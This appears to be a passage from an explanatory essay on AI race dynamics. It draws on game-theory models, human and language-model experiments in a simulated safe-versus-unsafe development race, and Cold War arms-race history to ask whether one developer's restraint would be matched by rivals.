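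If only one of the three labs adopts the slow pace, Gan's formula gives a risk of about 61 percent, compared with 75 percent if none do and 6 percent if all do. One lab's restraint lowers the risk because each lab contributes a third of the danger. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so if only one of two equally advanced firms slowed down, the risk would stay the same. Someone who says that a single company's pause would change nothing, even if rivals didn't respond, is assuming that the danger comes from the leader alone.

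In Gan's model, rivals may respond to one lab's slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. The slowdown makes them more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But they may also gain more from extra speed than before. After a small slowdown by one of *N* labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four. Gan uses three labs and sets the prize at exactly three times, so the rivals do not react to a small slowdown, though they partly match a large one. If the prize were slightly smaller, they would speed up after a small slowdown.

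## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Mathematical models predict what calculating players would do, while experiments show what people actually do when *defecting* (game theory's term for acting uncooperatively) gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Experiments also give rough values for *r*, the chance that a rival races if one races, and *q*, the chance that a rival races if one holds back, but these values are for students and online workers, not AI developers.

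### Choosing with and without knowing the other's move

For *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Shafir and Tversky had people play one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Eighty participants each played a series of games, with a new opponent every time, and did not learn the results as they went (*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The experimenters told them in some games that the opponent had defected, in others that the opponent had cooperated, and in the rest nothing about the opponent's choice. Participants defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 84 percent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they did not know (Nasu and Maruyama, *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, 2026).

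For someone deciding whether to hold back in full view of a rival, the relevant rates are 97 and 84 percent (*r* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.84). The players responded only slightly to cooperation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 2 and 0), racing against such players is worth 2.06 and holding back 0.48. The rates imply that between 13 and 16 percent of players matched their rivals, but at least two-thirds would have to do so for holding back to be worth as much as racing.

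The 63 percent is harder to explain. By dominance reasoning, someone who would defect after learning the other player's choice, whatever it was, should also defect without knowing it. Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know the choice often fail to think through each possibility. They also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, while knowing that it can't. *Translucent Players* (2014) formally models a similar idea, in which players believe that others may partly detect what they are about to do and react to it.

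The pattern is not necessarily a mistake. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence about what a like-minded opponent will do, but only while the opponent's choice is unknown. She could therefore cooperate when she doesn't know it and defect once she does. Some researchers have argued that the three rates violate ordinary probability theory, because 63 does not lie between 84 and 97. Nasu and Maruyama reply that this argument assumes everyone in the uninformed group privately felt certain what the opponent had chosen. Their own model allows people to be unsure, and it can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore shows that the observed rates are compatible with probability theory, but because it would fit any other such rates equally well, it doesn't explain why people chose as they did.

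Later experiments found a weaker version of the effect. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, tested 72 students over 150 rounds each against fictitious opponents. The students defected 80 percent of the time when told their opponent had defected, 70 percent when told their opponent had cooperated, and 64 percent when told nothing. Only four of the seven prisoner's dilemma experiments listed in *Brainwave Phase Stability* had a lower defection rate in the uninformed group than in both informed groups.

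If the effect is real, it complicates the advice to make restraint visible. In both Shafir and Tversky's experiment and the one by Xin and colleagues, people who knew that the other player had cooperated defected more often than people who didn't know the other player's choice. But a developer can seldom hide its choice from a rival for long, and players who knew the other's choice still cooperated more often after cooperation than after defection.

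In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) studied responses directly by having one player move first and the other reply. They varied the payoffs and compared British with American participants and men with women. The first player's move affected the reply more than any other variable did, which suggests that people who cooperated were mostly returning a favor rather than being kind to everyone. But cooperation declined with repetition, and people returned it less often when doing so cost them more. That last result is discouraging for anyone who expects an AI company to return a favor when it might lose its lead by doing so.

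### When there may be another round

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated with the same partner. Each round of a repeated game had a random chance of being followed by another, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Participants played many such games in a row with changing partners, and their behavior changed with experience.

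From these data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round under one set of payoffs. After rescaling, those payoffs match Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrix with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which a mutual race is worth 1.

| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
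| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly took the future into account. A likely next round made a large difference only after players had played many games, when it raised cooperation from 20 to 81 percent. Developers will not be able to repeat the AI race fifteen times with new partners. Executives and diplomats have experience of other long rivalries, but nobody knows whether it carries over, so the beginners' results (top row) may be as good a guide to the AI race as the experienced players' results (bottom row).

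In experiments, people often fail to sustain cooperation even when it can last in theory. In the opening round of the seventh game, 49 percent of people cooperated when lasting cooperation was possible in theory, compared with 14 percent when it was not. One reason is that people are unsure whether their partner will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating with someone who defected.

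They therefore also considered a stricter condition, called *risk dominance*. Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance that the partner will always defect and an even chance that the partner will cooperate until somebody defects. Cooperating is the better reply if the chance of another round is at least

(*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*)

Here *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, *g* is 1 and *l* is 2, so the chance of another round must be at least 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for the grim strategy. If a government rates being left behind at −10 instead of 0, the first threshold rises to 93 percent and the second stays at 50 percent. Fear of being left behind can therefore prevent cooperation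 that both sides would benefit from and could sustain.

By the fifteenth game, 63 percent of people cooperated in the opening round when the stricter condition held and 20 percent when it did not. Cooperation still varied a lot among experiments that met the condition. In one, 86 percent of people cooperated, and in another about a third did, though both had an 87.5 percent chance of another round. The main difference was the loss from cooperating alone, which was a third of the benefit of mutual cooperation in the first experiment and three and a half times that benefit in the second.

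If players fail to cooperate because they doubt each other, moving first should help, because the second player no longer has to guess what the first will do. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022) note in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* that, in theory, cooperation is possible under the same conditions whether players move in turn or at the same time. But in their experiment, taking turns raised cooperation by around 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, and made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. This is the best laboratory evidence for going first with a visible act of restraint, and it applies when a rival has some reason to cooperate but isn't sure it is safe.

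### An AI race with online workers

In all of those experiments, a player who fell behind in one round could start level in the next. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let a lead build up from round to round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

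Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Both then saw the other's choice and each company's progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

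Unsafe development also paid more within each round. The amounts are in points, with 100 points worth £2:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **One is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **One is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development strictly dominated safe development in every round. Two unsafe players also earned more in a round than two safe ones, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. At the end, the company that was further ahead won 100 points, or each company won 50 in a tie. The reason to be safe was that a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. A company that finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

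Over a whole race, the expected payoffs from always being safe or always being unsafe were:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, these are the payoffs of a trust dilemma. But players could also mix the two, and a single unsafe round was enough to win the race by half a step against a rival that was always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, playing one unsafe round carried a setback risk of under 7 percent and was worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. The temptation to cheat was therefore much stronger than the table suggests.

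### How players responded to their rivals

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They had expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and those who had taken bigger gambles in an earlier task to act less safely in the race. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for participants' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk.

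They then looked for other explanations of unsafe choices by estimating, from 2,888 decisions by 338 people, how much each feature of the race changed the odds of an unsafe choice. The last column below applies each estimate to someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option.

| What had happened | Odds of an unsafe choice multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe (simpler analysis) | 2.4 | 70% |
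| Rival's last move was unsafe and one's own was safe | 1.8 | 65% |
| One was a step further ahead, after two safe moves | 0.74 | 43% |
| One's own first move of the race was unsafe | 1.2 | 55% |

The rival's last move had the largest and most consistent effect, but the evidence for it is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others overall. There, the effect shrank to an odds ratio of 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs settling into a shared habit rather than from players reacting to each other's latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next. An experiment could isolate that effect by using a scripted rival that plays safe or unsafe at random.

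The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people play more safely only after both players had made a safe move, and this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who like taking risks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being behind. The effect of the first move was also small, and it was only marginally significant once the analysis accounted for the later history of the race.

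The same test can be applied to the size of the response to the rival. People chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time overall, and the odds were 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. This implies that they chose it roughly 67 percent of the time after an unsafe move (*r* = 0.67) and 46 percent after a safe one (*q* = 0.46). With *r* at 0.67, holding back is better only if *q* is below 0.11 in the original prisoner's dilemma, and below 0.34, 0.45 and 0.67 in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's three revised matrices. A *q* of 0.46 is low enough only in the third revised matrix, the trust dilemma, though it is just above the limit in the second. This reading is generous to holding back, because it treats the whole association as a response to the rival.

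Copying also spreads unsafe play as easily as safe play. If two players each copy the other's last move, they keep playing the same way when they start with the same move, whether safe or unsafe. If one starts safe and the other unsafe, they swap moves every round. In the experiment, many people opened with an unsafe move and then reacted to their rival, so there was more unsafe play to copy than safe play.

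Real participants copied their rivals only some of the time, which limits how far a safe or unsafe move spreads. On the estimates above, playing safe instead of unsafe lowers the rival's chance of playing unsafe by 21 percentage points in the next round. That change lowers one's own chance by only about 4 points in the round after, so the effect of a single safe move fades quickly. Even if a company always played safe, its rival would still play unsafe in about 46 percent of rounds.

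To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that gradually adopts whichever strategies earn the most. Players who are always unsafe take over when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the winners open with an unsafe move and then copy their rival, and at 90 percent they open safely and then copy. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, the simulation predicts almost no unsafe play at 90 percent, but they observed 56 percent. It fits the data better when payoffs have a weak influence and behavior is often random. The simulation is more useful for showing that copying can survive in a race than for predicting how much people will race.

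Several features of the experiment probably made participants more responsive to their rivals than AI developers would be. Participants saw each of their rival's moves immediately, whereas companies can train models in secret for months. They had one rival instead of several. They were also playing for only £2, and Clark and Sefton's results suggest that people return cooperation less readily when doing so costs them more. But developers can talk to each other, sign agreements and build a reputation over years, which the participants could not do.

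The danger in the experiment also fell only on the winner, so a cautious player could escape it by losing. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe rival was safer than winning. Holding back would not offer this protection if a rival's AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone. That weakens the self-interested reason for caution, but strengthens the case for getting the rival to be cautious too.

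### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models through the same two-player race, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the people in the original experiment were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 to 83 percent:

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
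| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Individual models also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group races with similar sequences of moves, which produced eleven patterns. People followed all eleven, while nearly every race by the two Claude models followed one of two, both of which opened with safe moves on each side. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves in essentially every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk and made unsafe moves 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level.

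A player's average rate of unsafe play reveals little about how it will respond to its rival, so it can't show whether the player is fixed or matching. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people were. But in a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It carried 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which was unsafe far less often than people. Even for people, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, so most of what they did remains unexplained.

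For races with three, four and five companies, Pham and colleagues tested only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more unsafe as the number of rivals grew. The comparison is rough because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races. Even if individual behavior were steady, the race as a whole would not stay safe. If companies chose independently at GPT-5-nano's rates, the chance that at least one was unsafe in a given round would be 41 percent with three companies and 71 percent with five.

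Probably not every model understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Its choices also varied with the story around the game when "P" stood for the safe option and "Q" for the unsafe one, but not when the letters were swapped, although the game was the same. A larger model may understand the race better, but plausible moves alone do not show that it does.

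### How far to trust role-play

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the character they were asked to play. Pham and colleagues gave them six descriptions of a company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the attitude to risk measured before the race had almost no relation to what they did in it (a correlation of −0.015). In a simulated race, a model told to act as an aggressive rival will therefore probably play aggressively, whether or not the real rival would.

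Human wargames share part of this problem. In exercises such as Intelligence Rising, people play governments and AI companies. They can bargain, threaten and look for allies, which participants in a two-choice experiment cannot, so a wargame may turn up a response that nobody had thought of. But it is a poor way to estimate how likely that response is, because the designers decide how fast AI advances and what a lead is worth, the players lose nothing if the scenario ends in catastrophe, and someone told to represent China may act out their own idea of what China would do. If they believe China never slows down, the game will produce a rival that races whatever the others do, and the result will appear to confirm that belief.

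Organizers could learn more about *r* and *q* by running the same scenario many times and secretly instructing one team to pause in half of the runs and race in the others. Comparing how the other teams behaved in each half would measure their response to a pause, though people who don't play wargames might respond differently.

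## What rivals did in past arms races

Arms races are better evidence than experiments or wargames of how governments behave when their survival seems to be at stake. Students playing for £2, or people acting out a government, may be a poor guide to that. Archives opened decades later also sometimes reveal what a rival was really doing. But a government either built a weapon or held back, so historians can observe how its rival responded to that choice and have to guess how it would have responded to the other. A single case can therefore provide evidence about *r* or *q*, but not both.

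### Racing against rivals that weren't

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved an American program in October 1941. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects, but that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one. German officials thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

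A dominance argument can hold despite this kind of mistake, because it rests on racing being the better choice whether or not the rival races. But many of the scientists wanted an American bomb only to deter Hitler from using a German one, and would have preferred that nobody had the bomb if Germany didn't. For them, step 3 of the argument for racing was false, so their case for building the bomb depended entirely on the prediction about Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. No other scientist did, which suggests that a project can continue after the belief that justified it is gone.

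The project also helped start a race with a different country, the Soviet Union. The Soviet effort was small until August 1945, according to Holloway, but two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned it into a crash program. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, but the timing suggests he was responding to the American one.

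The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 set off a second scare. The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, far more than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief in a "missile gap" by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, later recalled that a secret estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. An earlier "bomber gap" had also turned out not to exist.

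Some people had doubted the missile gap all along. Holloway notes that President Eisenhower had seen spy plane photographs that showed no rapid Soviet build-up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that dissenters in the Army and Navy were sidelined, and argues that better intelligence could have delayed the deployment of these missiles. By 1962, the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 36.

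In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, mainly, Holloway thinks, to improve the Soviet position against the United States. The Americans had been racing to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist, but later in the 1960s the Soviet Union became a real competitor by greatly expanding its force of intercontinental missiles. This fits the view that rivals match each other's build-ups, although the Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in Cuba.

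Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, sees a warning for AI in both episodes. He worries that well-meaning experts will convince themselves of an "AGI gap" and support a crash program against a rival that doesn't have one. He argues that people should be highly confident the rival has a crash program before they support one themselves. The evidence might include the rival's spending, its use of computing power, and whether its best researchers have stopped publishing. He also advises suspicion of secrecy, because it kept people who could have corrected both myths from doing so.

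Belfield acknowledges that two stories do not establish a general pattern, and that intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. The first Soviet atomic test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. His warning also applies less directly to AI companies, which sell their products openly, so nobody has to guess whether OpenAI or Google is building advanced AI. But people can still be badly wrong about how advanced a rival's unreleased work is, or how fast the rival would go without competition.

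### The hydrogen bomb decision

By the autumn of 1949, a Soviet test had shown that the United States had a rival able to build nuclear weapons. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, responded by proposing an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, producing a much larger explosion. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

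In its report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and its power would be limited only by the difficulty of delivering it. None of the eight members present supported a crash program to build it, though they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and studies of how to produce more bomb material.

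They disagreed about what to do if the Soviet Union went ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super. They accepted that the Russians might build one, but said an American program would not deter them and the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In effect, they rejected step 2 of the argument for racing, because they thought the United States would do better by holding back even if its rival raced. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

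The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test. This was an objection to step 4, because the Soviet Union's choice might depend on the American one if the United States made its restraint conditional and could tell whether the Soviets were complying.

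The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied with an almost pure version of the argument for racing. They wrote that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why the Soviet Union would follow an American example. On January 31, 1950, he and two other advisers took their recommendation to President Truman in a seven-minute meeting. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice.

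Truman asked whether the Soviet Union *could* build the hydrogen bomb, but not whether it would or whether its decision depended on his. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, examined this omission in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between building the bomb and renouncing it alone, but that it was a mistake for nobody to have offered him a third option. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which is close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested, and continued theoretical research in the meantime. The same methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test would have revealed a violation.

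Bundy gave several reasons why the idea failed. Truman wanted to decide before the public could debate the matter, and the advisers kept their report secret while supporters of the bomb lobbied hard. The Soviet Union had already rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, so any looser proposal looked weak. Supporters and opponents of the bomb also came to treat each other as enemies, and Bundy suspected that this pushed Oppenheimer into opposing the bomb outright when he might have looked for a compromise.

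### Would Stalin have held back?

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban, and he wrote that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation about building the hydrogen bomb. Soviet records later made this less certain. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov reported in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that Soviet scientists had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb program ready by mid-1949, but that Soviet leaders put off any new decision until Truman announced his. A special committee took up the matter within four days of the announcement, and on February 26 the government ordered the development of a one-megaton weapon.

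This sequence is good evidence that Truman's decision affected when the Soviet Union committed itself, but much weaker evidence that Stalin would have held back if Truman had, because Soviet research was already well advanced by then. Goncharov explains in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over documents on American hydrogen bomb research in March 1948, and that three months later the Soviet government ordered its own scientists to find out whether such a weapon was feasible. That autumn, Andrei Sakharov thought of the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Soviet leaders may have waited through the second half of 1949 partly because they were still busy with the atomic bomb.

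People who knew the Soviet system well doubted that restraint would have worked. Sakharov, who later became a dissident, thought his government might have taken an American renunciation for "a clever feint", according to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated, because Stalin was malevolent and suspicious, according to a notice of his book *Stalin and the Bomb* in Amok Dispatch. Holloway also finds that Stalin became less willing to compromise in the late 1940s because he feared that concessions would look like weakness. Moscow would have found an American promise to stop hard to believe, since Fuchs had told it about secret American research.

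These doubts most weaken the majority's plan, which relied on setting an example. They matter less for Fermi and Rabi's plan, which did not require either side to trust the other. Stalin could have agreed to a test ban, continued his research and broken the ban when he had something to test. The United States would then have known that he had cheated, and it would have lost only time by trying.

Strauss thought that this lost time could have been fatal. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he concluded that the advisory committee had been basically right. He calculated that if the United States had started in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953, even at its original pace it would have exploded its first full hydrogen bomb in April 1956, five months after the Soviet Union tested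 a comparable one. In the meantime it would still have had its atomic bombs. Holloway puts the American stockpile at 369 weapons in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful.

Strauss and York disagreed about whether the United States could catch up after a pause. As with a trial pause in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fairly small chance that the rival will follow is enough to justify pausing only if the side that pauses can make up the lost ground. York thought an attempt to stop the bomb by agreement had much less than an even chance of success, but if he was right that the United States could have caught up, that chance may still have been enough to justify trying.

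York's worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the Soviet program would have moved just as fast without American tests to learn from. Goncharov describes two occasions when American tests spurred it on. A month after the first American thermonuclear explosion in November 1952, the head of the Soviet program told his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. Then reports of a huge American test in March 1954 convinced them that an efficient design existed and that it was different from the ones they were working on. They discovered the right principle within weeks.

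Bundy, however, pointed out a weakness in York's case. A president who had held back and then seen the Soviet Union test a hydrogen bomb first would have suffered serious political damage at home, even if the country had been in no real danger.

### Four acts of restraint

The hydrogen bomb decision shows how a rival responded to racing. Four later cases show how rivals responded to restraint.

| Act of restraint | Could the rival's compliance be checked? | What the rival did |
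|---|---|---|
| US halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Yes, from a distance | Signed a treaty within two months |
| US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Barely | Announced similar withdrawals within eight days |
| Soviet halt to all nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Mostly | Kept testing |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its program |

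In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Osgood had recommended this kind of announced, conditional first step. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty lasted, but it allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

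On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. He did not wait for a treaty, and on October 5 Mikhail Gorbachev announced much the same for the Soviet Union. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service, although neither could inspect what the other had done.

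Gorbachev had been less successful with his own first step. In August 1985 he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, invited the United States to do the same, and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that small explosions were hard to detect, and that the United States needed to test new warheads. In 1986 the Soviet Union allowed American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near its main test site, but the administration still refused. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

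President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Belfield lists this as another race based on a mistake, because Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, the Soviet Union may have been willing to match restraint it believed in, but the United States could not tell it apart from a rival that would build the weapons whatever the United States did.

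These cases don't support the idea that verification determined whether rivals matched restraint. One of the two matched acts was easy to check, and so was one of the two unmatched ones. Verification did affect how restraint failed. The United States openly refused to stop testing, so Gorbachev knew his restraint was unmatched and could resume. Compliance with the ban on biological weapons was hard to check, so the Soviet Union could accept the ban and break it for two decades.

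How much the rival had to give up explains more. Khrushchev gave up little in 1963, since he could go on testing underground. By late 1991, Gorbachev had good reasons of his own to bring short-range warheads back from republics that were breaking away. The Reagan administration, by contrast, wanted new warheads, and the Soviet military saw a use for biological weapons that the American military mostly did not.

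Domestic politics partly determined what each government saw as a drawback of racing. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but it backed down before a summit. Congress imposed a halt to testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The institutes and officials who ran the Soviet biological weapons program had a stake in its growth, and secrecy prevented any legislature or press from challenging them.

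If rivals match restraint mainly when they have little to lose, the cases where they matched it are weaker evidence of influence than they look. A rival that wanted to stop anyway might have done so without being asked. Khrushchev had already been negotiating over a test ban, and Kennedy's speech also announced that new talks would take place in Moscow. Both acts of restraint probably still helped, Kennedy's by making an agreement easier to reach and Bush's by giving Gorbachev political cover to move quickly. But this is a smaller effect than persuading a rival that was determined to race to hold back.

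The American decision of 1969 also shows that restraint can be sensible even when it influences no one. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and its own biological weapons added little. Being the only side without a weapon is not always worse than both sides having it, as the majority of the advisory committee had argued about the hydrogen bomb.

### Statistics on how great powers respond

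Rivals matched two of these four acts, which would put *q* at about 0.5. That estimate is very unreliable, because these cases are well known for how they turned out, and nobody has a list of all the times a government quietly held back and its rival took no notice.

Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by studying everything that rival governments did to each other, or at least everything that reached the news. They give each reported event a score, from very hostile to very cooperative, and test whether one country's score predicts another's later behavior. The idea goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, from 1939:

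change in rival's arms = fear × one's own arms − fatigue × rival's arms + grievance

Fear measures how strongly the rival reacts to one's own arms, and fatigue measures how much the burden of its existing arms restrains it. The rival's arms stop changing when the right-hand side of the equation is zero. If fear is half as large as fatigue, permanently cutting one's own forces by 100 missiles would eventually lead the rival to cut 50. The model therefore allows one side's restraint to spread to the other, but Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) report in their review of the field, *Reciprocity in International Studies*, that the evidence for it is weak.

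The best-known study of this kind, Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), uses three sets of scored events to examine the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. Its statistical model predicts how each country treats another based on its own past behavior, how the other has treated it, and what the third country has been doing. Including a country's own past behavior separates response from habit, since a government that was friendly last month will probably be friendly this month whatever its rival does.

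They found both habit and reciprocity in how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated each other. Cooperation tended to bring cooperation in return, and relations improved over the decades, with repeated setbacks. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, none of the three countries consistently answered cooperation with hostility or hostility with cooperation. That is some evidence against replacing rivals, which would respond to friendliness with hostility. But as China and the Soviet Union each got on better with the United States, they became more hostile to each other.

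Other researchers have found weaker effects. Using the same three countries, Rajmaira and Ward found no short-term reciprocity. Each country mostly continued its own past behavior, and relations drifted back to a long-run normal level after each disturbance. Goldstein later found that the United States and China had strong habits and responded only weakly to each other, each returning less than it received. Leng found that states in crises reciprocated threats more strongly than cooperation. If that also holds for AI, racing is more likely to make rivals race than restraint is to make them stop.

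Responsiveness also changed over time. The United States reciprocated fairly consistently early in the Cold War and less so later, while the Soviet Union did the reverse. This fits what happened to Gorbachev's test halt, and it means a rival's record from one decade may be a poor guide to its behavior in the next. Responsiveness also differs between pairs of countries. The later study *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* found that many pairs reciprocated, punishing lapses but eventually forgiving them. Countries in pairs without reciprocity were more likely to exploit each other's cooperation.

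All of this work measures diplomacy in general, of which weapons programs are only a small part. It also misses whatever governments keep secret. When the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972, the news reported it as cooperation, and nothing in the public record showed the biological weapons program that followed.

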